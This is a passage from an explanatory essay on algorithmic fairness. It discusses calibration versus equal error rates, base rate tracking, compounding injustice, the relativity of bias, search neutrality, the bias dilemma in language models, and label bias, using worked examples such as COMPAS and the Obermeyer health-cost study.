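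Hellman accepts that infra-marginality can make this appearance misleading. A court could hold both groups to the same standard and still have different ratios because their base rates differ. She concludes that unequal ratios are a sign of possible unfairness but do not amount to unfairness by themselves. They give officials reason to spend more on checking the records, and to hesitate before using those records in case past injustice produced the difference in base rates. She thinks history makes this much more likely for Black and white Americans than for two random groups. Hedden also accepts that failing a test can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree more about what else fairness requires than about error rates.

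Hellman prefers to remedy unequal error ratios by making a program more accurate, even if it has to use race to do so. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a program given each defendant's race could count unstable housing only for white defendants. She argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many developers assume.

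The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equal error rates more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem he calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble struggle to show it. This can make error rates unequal. If a bank lends only to people with savings, for example, it may wrongly reject a larger share of creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged group than from other groups.

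| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, has savings | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, has no savings | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, has savings | 20 | 10 |
| Would default, has no savings | 20 | 60 |
| Share of savers who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-savers who would repay | 50% | 50% |
| Share of reliable people refused a loan | 20% | 60% |

Scores of 0.8 for savers and 0.5 for everyone else are calibrated in both districts. But the bank refuses reliable people from the poor district three times as often as reliable people from the rich one. Long would reply that the bank also refuses non-savers from the rich district, so it refuses nobody because of where they live. That is true of the bank's rule, but living in a poor district may be part of why someone has no savings. The gap in error rates shows how much harder it is for reliable people there to prove themselves.

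It is less clear that equalizing the rates would solve the problem. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticize another defense of equal error rates, the philosopher Sune Holm's argument that they give people with equal claims equal chances. They point out that a group's error rate need not be any member's chance of error. In the example, the bank refuses 20 percent of reliable people in the rich district, but no one there has a 20 percent chance of refusal, because savers are certain to get a loan and non-savers are certain not to. The bank could bring the poor district's rate down to 20 percent by lending to two-thirds of the non-savers there, chosen by lottery. Non-savers in the rich district would still have no chance of a loan. Equal rates therefore do not guarantee fair treatment for each person, though unequal rates can still reveal a disadvantage.

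### Base rate tracking

A model can also exaggerate the differences that injustice has produced. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a test for this called *base rate tracking*. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines it as the requirement that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that treating groups differently requires a proportional difference between them.

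Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 25 percent, and a program gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.9 | 750 | 125 |
| Positives among them | 450 (60%) | 75 (60%) |
| People who score 0.1 | 250 | 875 |
| Positives among them | 50 (20%) | 175 (20%) |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Average score | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, so the program has the looser kind of calibration that applies to COMPAS. But the average scores differ by 0.5 and the base rates by only 0.25, so the program makes the groups look twice as different as they are. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.2 would make the scores fully calibrated, with averages of 0.5 and 0.25. Fully calibrated scores always pass Eva's test, because each group's average score equals its base rate. The test is most useful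 for programs with only the looser kind of calibration, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* considers it for COMPAS.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates. For average scores, the proof is short. Suppose negatives average *x* and positives average *y* in both groups. A group with base rate *p* then has an average score of

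(1−p)x + py = x + p(y−x)

The averages of two groups therefore differ by *y*−*x* times the difference in their base rates. Base rate tracking requires *y*−*x* to be 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0. Replacing full calibration with Eva's weaker test does not remove the conflict.

Eva's position is closer to Hedden's than to Hellman's. Eva's test limits exaggeration, but it allows a model to reproduce a real difference in full, whatever caused it. The corrected scores in the example would pass even if discrimination were the only reason for group A's higher base rate. The second half of the test also rules out some corrections, since a developer who lowered group A's scores to make up for past injustice would shrink the gap below 0.25 and fail. Eva thinks this half is well motivated, because it would be unfair to women to predict that they reoffend about as often as men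 when they reoffend much less. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences, as when an airport screens every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose more risk.

### Two assumptions about what data show

Some people who want equal results for two groups think that the groups differ less than the data suggest. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, provide a way to state this. They distinguish the construct, which nobody can observe, from the recorded features that stand in for it and from the decisions based on those features. Which method of achieving fairness works depends on how the construct relates to the record. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes the two extreme assumptions that they consider:

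- "What you see is what you get": the record shows people almost as they are.
- "We are all equal": the groups are alike in the construct, so differences between them in the record come from distortion.

Suppose applicants from group A average 70 points on an admissions test and those from group B average 60. If the ten-point gap reflects a real difference in ability, people with similar scores are similarly able, and a university should treat them alike by using one cutoff for everyone, even if it admits fewer people from group B. If the test instead understates group B's ability by ten points, someone from group B with a 60 is as able as someone from group A with a 70, and a single cutoff would treat equally able people differently. The university should then add ten points to group B's scores or admit the same share of each group, a policy called demographic parity.

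The test scores can't show which assumption is right. The ten-point gap is the sum of a real difference and a difference in distortion, and the two parts could be ten and zero, zero and ten, or six and four. Testing more applicants would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how it divides. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains in its critique of the framework that Friedler and colleagues treat the construct as unknowable, so an assumption about it has to come from somewhere other than the scores.

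Other evidence can make one assumption more plausible. If students from group B earned better college grades than students from group A with the same test scores, the test probably understated group B's ability. But that inference relies on the grades, which teachers may also distort. The university eventually has to trust a measure it has not checked against ability itself.

Neither assumption describes Aliyah. Her record accurately shows that she has fewer skills, but the difference is unjust. Someone who accepts Hellman's principle can therefore favor a correction without believing that the groups are equally skilled today. If the groups had equal potential at birth, the later difference would be suspicious, and a university has to decide whether it is selecting for potential or for present skill.

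Choosing a statistical test of fairness is partly a moral decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that we must first decide what justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, effort or contribution. People who are equal in that respect should have the same prospects whatever their group. If only the quality of a paper justifies its grade, then students with equally good papers should have equal chances of an A, which requires equal error rates across groups. If effort justifies the grade, a grading program could have equal error rates across groups for both good and bad papers and still be unfair to a group that had to work harder to write good ones.

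### Would the evidence survive in a just world?

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) argues that Hellman's principle misses a moral difference between kinds of evidence. The paper compares two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, this system searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. If segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighborhoods, both systems will send more police there, and innocent residents will face more wrongful stops. Hellman's principle counts against both, but the camera system seems less unfair.

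To explain the difference, Loi and colleagues propose a counterfactual test of whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. To apply it, one finds the mechanism that makes the evidence informative, checks whether injustice is part of it, and if so imagines the mechanism without the injustice. A camera would still record a robber in a just city. Records of past crime would be much less informative to the police if housing discrimination and underfunded schools had never concentrated poverty in certain neighborhoods. Some crime records pass the test, however, because pickpockets would still work in crowded train stations and a series of break-ins on one block would still be a reason to watch it.

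Loi and colleagues think risk assessment tools like COMPAS largely fail, because their accuracy depends on facts such as prior arrests, address and employment, which reflect disadvantage. A tool that used only the seriousness of the present offense, credible threats and statements about fleeing could pass. They do not want courts or hospitals to discard all evidence that fails. They recommend caution in using it to punish or restrict people, but see the failure as an extra reason to use it to help them. If injustice has given some communities a higher risk of diabetes, that strengthens the case for using the risk estimates to direct preventive care to them.

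Their medical examples show what the test adds to Hellman's principle. In one, a drug works less well in people with diabetes, which injustice has made more common in poor communities. The biological link would exist in a just world too, so the evidence passes the test. In another, people in unstable housing benefit less from a drug because they miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. That evidence fails the test, and the hospital can offer transport or housing support instead of refusing treatment. Denying the drug would compound injustice in both cases, but the hospital could remove the obstacle only in the second.

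The test is harder to apply when the mechanism is mixed or unknown. Loi and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure what a just world would be like, but argue that reasonable confidence is enough. Such confidence is plausible for eyewitnesses, who would still see suspects run away, and fairly plausible for zip codes, which would probably predict little about creditworthiness without segregation. Prior convictions are harder, since some of their predictive power may come from unequal policing and some from habits that would exist anywhere. The test also gives Aliyah little protection. Someone without the skills for a job would do it badly in a just world too, so the evidence against her passes. The test therefore works better as an addition to Hellman's principle than as a replacement.

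### Looking beyond the prediction

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) argues that researchers define fairness too narrowly. It distinguishes *formal* fairness, which means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision, from *substantive* fairness, which means reducing the social hierarchies that put some groups below others. Green imagines a risk assessment that predicts reoffending perfectly, and so is calibrated and has equal error rates. Black defendants have higher rates of reoffending, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination, so a court that followed the predictions would jail a larger share of them. If that result is unjust, calibration and equal error rates are not enough for justice, even together.

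Green recommends two kinds of reform. The first reduces the differences between groups before anyone makes a prediction, which would bring base rates closer together and so weaken the conflict between the statistical tests. In college admissions, this would mean funding schools more equally and widening the definition of academic ability. The second would leave that conflict in place but reduce the harm to people who receive unfavorable predictions, for example by creating more ways to have a good life without a degree.

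Green is right that the theorems do not limit what a society can do about inequality. But "escaping" them by reducing inequality could take decades, and until then judges will face the same conflict whenever they decide which defendants to release. Green answers that courts can respond to high risk in ways other than jail, and that adopting a risk assessment makes jail seem like the natural response.

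Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects to using group comparisons as the main way to judge these systems. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Comparing Black and white defendants cannot settle whether a state may do that, because the answer depends on what the state owes every defendant. The same applies to the right to an explanation or an appeal. As an example of harm from missing procedural protections, Narayanan cites the Dutch government's use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, which led to a scandal and the resignation of the whole cabinet.

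His other example is hiring software that scores applicants from video interviews. One such tool gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like that could treat men and women identically and still be worthless. Narayanan calls fairness audits of such products "a bandage for a bandage", because the software already distracts employers from the flaws in their hiring methods. He acknowledges that public pressure over discrimination has had some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. He also accepts that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms. His objection shows that correcting for historical injustice would not be enough to make a system acceptable, though it doesn't show that such injustice is irrelevant.

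### Which wrongs to correct, and where

Anyone who wants to correct for history has to say which parts of it count. Hellman discusses Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and brother are in prison. Data suggest that such a background predicts reoffending, but it may be a misfortune rather than an injustice. Hellman is less sure that compounding a misfortune is wrong than compounding an injustice, though she doesn't rule it out. If misfortune counts, the principle applies to a huge range of features, since nobody chooses their parents or childhood. Otherwise, Brett has a complaint only if someone can show that an injustice contributed to his family's troubles.

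Hellman sets no cutoff date for past wrongs, but the principle covers only an injustice and its direct effects. Darnell's low salary is a direct effect of discrimination against him. It is less clear whether his daughter's weaker school record would be one, and the link becomes harder to establish with each generation. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely an action is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. She allows that public policy may require more certainty.

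*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) offers a rival account that avoids tracing causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, banks and other institutions should care whether their algorithms perpetuate inequality along lines such as race, because this pattern does harm. A bank could act on this without deciding how much of Darnell's salary is due to discrimination. But the account doesn't explain Amy's claim as well, since charging her for her partner's violence would seem wrong even if abuse were equally common in every group.

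Someone also has to decide how large a correction should be. Narayanan argues that this is unavoidably a question of values that needs political debate, although technical language can make it look like a matter for experts. A software company that lowered some people's scores based on its own view of history would be making policy without saying so. The insurance laws that protect women like Amy are easier to defend, because legislators passed them openly and they bind every insurer.

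A correction can also hurt the group it is supposed to help. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose argument Hellman discusses, points out that in much violent crime the victim and the offender are of the same race. If a court releases more Black defendants who are dangerous in order to equalize error rates, many of the additional victims may be Black. Huq would therefore judge a program by its effects on the minority as a whole. Hellman thinks the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people the program scores, whatever the effects on others. That may be right about fairness to defendants, but legislators choosing a policy cannot ignore the victims. How much such a correction reduces accuracy or safety depends on the data.

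Long's example of payments to people at high risk shows a similar danger when officials use scores to give help. Mayson argues that courts should respond to risk "with support rather than restraint" wherever possible. If they did, lowering Black defendants' scores to make up for past injustice would deprive some of them of that support, although the same adjustment would protect them from a court that jails people with high scores. A developer therefore can't know which correction would help without knowing how officials will use the score.

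This is a good reason to correct for injustice in decisions rather than in risk estimates, as Hedden prefers. Hellman's principle allows this because the principle concerns what people do. An insurer can know Amy's true risk and still charge her the ordinary price. But separating the two works only if someone makes a separate decision after seeing the score. At St George's the program itself made the initial selection, so a correction at that stage would have had to go into the program.

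## The view that bias is relative to a stated aim

On a fourth view, a program can only be biased by some standard, so the question of whether COMPAS was biased, on which ProPublica and Northpointe seemed to disagree, was incomplete. COMPAS was biased by the standard of equal error rates and roughly unbiased by the standard of predictive parity. People who hold this view want developers to say what a model is for before anyone judges it.

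### Bias as a broken symmetry

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. In an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, he traces the word to lawn bowling in the 1500s. Players rolled balls weighted on one side, and this "bias" made the balls curve away from a straight path.

Whether someone is biased can depend on their role. A review in Public Discourse (2023) retells Kelly's example of Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw him commit the crime.

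The definition also explains why people who agree about what happened can still argue about bias. They may disagree about whether the departures from the norm were systematic, or about whether anyone ought to follow the norm.

But some systematic departures from a norm don't look like bias. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalizes the attacker for a collision that was the defender's fault. He does this equally often to both teams, so he is incompetent but not biased. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as someone who keeps making the same mistake in long division, and says his cleaned-up version of the concept may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer objects that Kelly's definition also counts systematic mistakes in logic as bias, which is a serious departure from ordinary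 usage.

Kelly's further idea about symmetry fits the referee's case better. He observes that bias typically breaks a rule to treat like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. The referee treats the two teams alike, so he breaks no symmetry. Similarly, a model that scores every applicant 0.1 too low has statistical bias but treats men and women alike. If it scored only women too low, it would break a symmetry that most people care about.

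This helps explain the COMPAS dispute, since the two sides disagreed about which cases were alike. Northpointe compared Black and white defendants who received the same rating, and ProPublica compared those who had the same outcome.

Kelly does not think that we should always treat like cases alike. He mentions Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. For Johnson, the donkey's problem is another case of underdetermination, and bias is whatever lets a thinker choose when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. Kelly answers in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical cases of bias do not involve underdetermination. An evaluator who ignores a woman's excellent mathematics grades, for example, may have all the evidence he needs. If Kelly is right, proving that every learner needs assumptions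 does not prove that every learner has the kind of bias people complain about.

### When a broken symmetry matters

*AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), by Gabriella Waters and Phillip Honenberger, applies Kelly's idea to AI and defines bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Many biases are then harmless or useful. A hospital program that gives more resources to patients at higher risk treats people unequally, which is what the hospital wants. Waters and Honenberger think a bias is unacceptable for one of three main reasons:

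- *Error bias* makes a model less accurate about the thing it represents.
- *Unfair inequality bias* distributes benefits or attention unfairly between people or groups.
- *Process bias* departs from a valid rule of procedure, such as a law of logic or probability.

In a 2024 preprint, Waters and Honenberger presented these as three kinds of broken symmetry. In the published version, they treat the three as reasons to object to a broken symmetry, which makes it easier to say that a bias exists but is harmless.

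The panel in the earlier example admits 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women with the same record. A model that reproduces these rates describes the panel's decisions without error bias, but if the men and women are equally able, it has an error bias as a measure of ability. Using it to select students would introduce a further bias by adding an unfair inequality, and another by violating a process standard if the school's rules require selectors to ignore sex.

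The classification helps critics answer a company that defends its product by pointing out that all models are biased. They can accept this and reply that the product is inaccurate, unfair or badly reasoned. But the classification doesn't determine which inequalities are unfair, and Waters and Honenberger accept that deciding this often requires a difficult ethical judgment about the particular case.

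In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) denies that "bias" has the harmless sense this approach relies on. If he is right, Waters and Honenberger should call the harmless cases asymmetries and keep "bias" for the others, but their three reasons for objecting would still apply.

### Why no search engine is neutral

In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. Foundem's founders began campaigning for "search neutrality", and in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service.

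Search engines usually aim to give relevant results, so Phillips-Brown calls one neutral only if no value other than relevance affects its rankings. He argues that this is impossible because relevance has several dimensions.

Suppose someone searches for "hurricanes". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and also covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. Another explains hurricanes only briefly but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative, while the second deals with better-known and more closely related topics. Phillips-Brown holds that the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each of these qualities should count. Neither page is more relevant overall, and they aren't equally relevant either. The search engine still has to put one of them first, so its ranking must depend on some other value.

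He makes the same argument about an admissions program that ranks applicants by merit. Here are three invented applicants, with marks out of 10.

| Applicant | Grades | Research |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 9 |
| Z | 5 | 4 |

If grades have weight *w* and research has weight 1−*w*, X's total is 5+4*w* and Y's is 9−3*w*. X therefore ranks above Y when

w > 4/7

or about 57 percent. The word "merit" does not tell a developer whether grades should count for 50 percent or 60 percent. Z comes last whatever the weights are.

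One might object that the searcher's purpose settles the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks rather than elsewhere. A page that is relevant to one of these questions may be useless for the other. Phillips-Brown agrees that purposes matter but argues that some are too imprecise to fix the weights. For example, a child who has just heard of hurricanes and wants to know more has no particular aspect of them in mind.

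Choosing the weights at random would not produce neutrality either. Phillips-Brown imagines a news outlet that will interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it picks at random from all six, each candidate has an equal chance, but a Republican will get the interview two-thirds of the time. If it picks a party at random and then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a 1 in 4 chance and each Republican only 1 in 8. The outlet therefore has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties before it can pick at random.

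The weakest step in Phillips-Brown's argument is the claim that no weighting is better than any other, which some philosophers dispute and he assumes without much argument. His reasoning also applies less directly to a model that predicts a panel's decisions. Its developer doesn't have to decide how much grades matter compared with research, because the panel has already done so and its past decisions are evidence of the weights it used. Such a model could come closer to neutrality, in his sense, than one that ranks people by merit, because it would adopt the panel's values, whatever they are.

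### Failing by one's own aim

Phillips-Brown distinguishes two kinds of bias, which keeps Google from dismissing every complaint on the grounds that no search engine is neutral. A system has the first kind, *failing-on-its-own-terms bias*, if its results depart systematically from its own aim. An admissions program that often ranked men like Z above women like X would be biased in this way, since Z is weaker in both respects. The developer couldn't defend it by saying that merit is hard to define.

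He thinks the European complaint against Google was of this kind. Google's shopping service may have been more relevant than its rivals, but probably not by enough to justify putting it at the top and them on the fourth page or lower.

His other example builds on work by the scholar Safiya Noble. In July 2022, the search "Filipina girls" returned sexualized pages on four major search engines. A defender could say that the prejudice lay in the websites and the people searching, and that the search engines only returned what people wanted. Phillips-Brown replies that a student researching the part Filipina girls played in civil rights movements would find these pages irrelevant, so for her the search engines failed at their stated aim. This is a good reply, although a two-word search gives little information about who is searching.

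A system has *other-values bias* if values other than its aim affect the results. Phillips-Brown thinks this is inevitable, but it takes two forms. The first is avoidable and occurs when another value overrides the aim, as when a search engine that aims for relevance buries a report about a politician's scandal to protect her party. The second occurs when relevance doesn't fully determine the order of results, so another value helps determine it. People can then reasonably object to which value was used, but not to the use of another value at all.

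Suppose Black-run businesses are less popular on average than white-run ones, and a company chooses the weight for popularity that is cheapest to compute. Black-run businesses will fall in the rankings if that weight is heavy and rise if it is light. Phillips-Brown would ask whether saving money is a legitimate reason for the choice and how the choice affects the rankings.

### The dilemma for language models

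Sometimes a model has two reasonable aims that conflict. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) distinguish *descriptive accuracy* (representing things as they are) from *normative correctness* (representing them as they ought to be). We normally want a camera to be accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine one called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. If it photographed a robbery, it would blur the robber, and the police would lose their evidence.

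Deery and Bailey's main example is word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. In 2016, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft showed that one such model completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Critics later pointed out that some versions of this test stop the model from repeating a word from the question, so it could not have answered "computer programmer". Such tests are therefore poor evidence of how biased a model is. But Deery and Bailey's argument depends only on the weaker claim that models pick up sexist patterns from what people write.

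Developers who remove such a pattern make the model less accurate about how people use language, and they may hide information that would help others study or fight sexism. If they keep the pattern, the model may spread it. The model's output can reach far more people than the original writers did, some of those readers will repeat the pattern, and developers may train later models on what those readers write.

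The dilemma arises only when a model is biased because it predicts human judgment accurately. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that the text used to train large language models underrepresents marginalized people. To the extent that this causes the bias, more representative sampling could make a model both more accurate and less prejudiced.

Deery and Bailey recommend usually correcting a model's outputs instead of the model itself. They compare this to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen, which keeps the judges' prejudices from affecting the result without removing those prejudices. The right correction depends on how the model is used. A program that captions a politician's speech should reproduce a sexist remark word for word so that viewers can hold him to account, but a chatbot should not give the same remark as its own answer to a question.

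Correcting outputs can be difficult too. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and since 2018 Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" as translations of the same short Turkish sentence. But when Deery and Bailey had it translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, it changed "he" to "she".

Deery and Bailey also admit that the dilemma arises again at the output stage. In 2018, women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that shows a higher share of women avoids reinforcing a stereotype but makes the shortage of women harder to see. They think developers have to weigh such drawbacks case by case.

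### A biased model as evidence

A model that faithfully predicts a prejudiced panel's judgments can help investigators detect the prejudice. They could give the model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the score fell from 0.3 for a man to 0.2 for a woman, they would have evidence that the panel had treated women worse. A developer who had already removed that difference from the model would have obscured the evidence.

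The test shows which features predict the panel's decisions, but investigators would still have to find out why. A model may give sex no weight and still reproduce the panel's prejudice through other features, as could have happened with GRADE. The panel may also have known things that weren't in the files, such as how an interview went.

Investigators can also use models of judges' decisions to choose where to look for prejudice. Suppose a model that uses only the legally relevant facts predicts 95 percent of a judge's bail decisions in theft cases but only 60 percent in assault cases. The facts seem to settle most of the theft cases, but in the assault cases the judge may often be close to indifferent, so a slight prejudice could change the decision. Investigators could start with the assault cases and check whether adding the defendant's race improves the predictions.

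Poor predictions do not prove that a judge is prejudiced, because the judge may have had information that the model lacked or may have been inconsistent. A judge who is always harsher to one group can be very predictable if the model knows each defendant's group or something closely related to it, so accurate predictions do not prove that the judge is fair.

The model that is good evidence against a panel would be a bad replacement for it because, like Frieda, it could be reliable as a witness and still be biased as a judge. If the university used it to choose students, women with the record in the example would still have two-thirds of the men's chance of admission.

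### Who sets the aim?

Dr Franglen wanted his program at St George's to choose applicants as his colleagues did, and by that standard it succeeded. Anyone who thinks it was biased has to appeal to a different standard or argue that copying the selectors was the wrong aim.

Phillips-Brown accepts this consequence. In December 2016, Google's top result for a search asking whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. Google explained that its algorithms calculate how relevant a page is to the query. Phillips-Brown agrees that the page was relevant, since a false answer can still be relevant. A search engine that aimed only at relevance would therefore have been right to rank it highly. The fault was in the aim, which should have included credibility. Google later stopped ranking the page highly because it was not credible.

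Stating the aim therefore clears up some confusion, but it turns the dispute about bias into one about which aim to pursue. It could also give developers an easy excuse, since a company could say its program only predicts what a panel would decide and then call it unbiased, however prejudiced the panel was.

Kelly answers that the norm has to be genuine, so a company cannot escape a duty to treat people fairly by leaving it out of the product description. Phillips-Brown answers that a system can have several aims, including the one its operator states, the one the operator secretly intends and one that the law requires. A search engine that is advertised as returning relevant results but secretly built to protect a political party is biased relative to its stated aim, even if it does what its operator intended. A selection program could likewise be biased relative to the aim that discrimination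 law sets for it, whatever its developer wanted. These answers show that a standard need not be arbitrary just because bias is relative to it, but they don't establish which norms are genuine, and Hedden and Hellman would still disagree about that.

A stated aim also gives little protection if people use the model for something else. Deery and Bailey note that developers often release language models publicly, and others may build them into many applications the developers never hear about. This happened with word2vec and BERT, two influential early models. Broward County also went beyond the original purpose of COMPAS when it used the program on people awaiting trial. A university that modeled its panel to check for prejudice would also have a working selection program, and a department short of reviewers might start using it.

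## When the thing predicted is itself a biased judgment

In the cases that Hedden and Hellman discuss, the records are usually right. Hedden's coins are labeled with their true chances, and Hellman's Aliyah does lack the skills the employer wants. A department that trains a model on its panel's past decisions can't assume that its records are right. It wants to find able students, so it treats the panel's decisions as a fair measure of ability. If the panel underrated one group, the training data has label bias.

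### A perfect copy of an unfair panel

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and half of each group is qualified. The panel admits 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in group A, but only 60 percent and 5 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, admitted | 450 | 300 |
| Qualified, rejected | 50 | 200 |
| Unqualified, admitted | 50 | 25 |
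| Unqualified, rejected | 450 | 475 |
| All admitted | 500 (50%) | 325 (32.5%) |

A model then copies the panel perfectly, scoring everyone the panel admits 1 and everyone else 0. The next table shows how well these scores match first the panel's decisions and then true qualification, which nobody could look up in real life.

| | A, by panel's labels | B, by panel's labels | A, by qualification | B, by qualification |
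|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Positives among people who score 1 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Positives among people who score 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Measured against the panel's labels, the model makes no errors, so it is calibrated and has equal error rates. It can pass both tests even though the base rates of admission differ, because perfect prediction is an exception to the theorems. But the model also reproduces the panel's prejudice, so an applicant from group B who is actually qualified is four times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. The groups are equally qualified, so the judges created the whole gap in base rates.

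When the panel's judgments are biased, predicting them more accurately can do harm. Suppose a model that matched the panel less closely also admitted 50 of the 200 qualified people from group B whom the panel had rejected. It would choose a better class, but an auditor using the panel's labels would record 50 false positives, all in group B, and might conclude that the model unfairly favored that group.

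The perfect copy fails only one of the three main tests, demographic parity, because it admits 50 percent of one group and 32.5 percent of the other. A copy of a fair panel could have the same admission rates. If only 281 people in group B were qualified and the panel treated both groups alike, it would admit 253 qualified and 72 unqualified applicants from group B, the same total of 325. We therefore cannot tell from the admission totals which of these panels made the decisions.

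Forcing the model to admit equal shares would not fix this either. It would have to admit 175 more people from group B, but it gives all 675 rejected applicants a score of 0, so its scores can't be used to choose among them. If the university chose by lottery, about 52 of the 175 would be qualified, and the group's false negative rate would fall only from 40 to 30 percent. A model with finer scores might do better if the people the panel nearly admitted were qualified more often than the other rejected applicants.

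In this example, the model's scores are calibrated as predictions of admission but not as estimates of qualification, because an applicant who scores 0 has a 10 percent chance of being qualified if they are in group A and a 30 percent chance if they are in group B. Hedden's defense of calibration therefore supports using such a model to select students only if the panel's decisions are a good measure of qualification.

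### When costs stood in for illness

The best-known example of label bias comes from American health care. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that identified patients for extra help with complex health problems. The program scored patients by predicting their medical costs in the coming year, and it did not use race as a feature. It automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

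The program predicted costs about equally well for both races. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less because they faced more obstacles to getting care, trusted the health system less and sometimes received different treatment from doctors. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill near the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

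The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
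| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three models look reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

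This is strong evidence that a poor choice of target can do a lot of harm, and that changing the target can prevent much of it. It doesn't establish that a count of chronic conditions is the right target. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, note that medical data underrecord illness in people with worse care, so a count of diagnoses may have a milder version of the same fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests the tool AEquity on the same three targets. From a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the data, the tool could identify which target produced the least bias. That would save a hospital a lot of data collection, but the tool can only choose among targets that people have already proposed.

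Label bias may also matter more than the shortage of data about disadvantaged groups, which gets more attention. Ceccon and colleagues took the training data from several popular datasets and either removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the literature had led them to expect. False labels did far more harm when the data also contained proxies for group membership, which let a model reproduce the group's lower labels.

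The experiment treated the labels in the original datasets as the truth. One of those datasets, COMPAS, records new arrests, not new crimes. The results show the effect of adding label bias to such data, but not how much bias the data already contained.

### Checking labels with an experiment

An audit study can find prejudice without measuring anyone's ability. Researchers assign sex, race or age to fictitious applications at random, so the groups should be equally strong on average.

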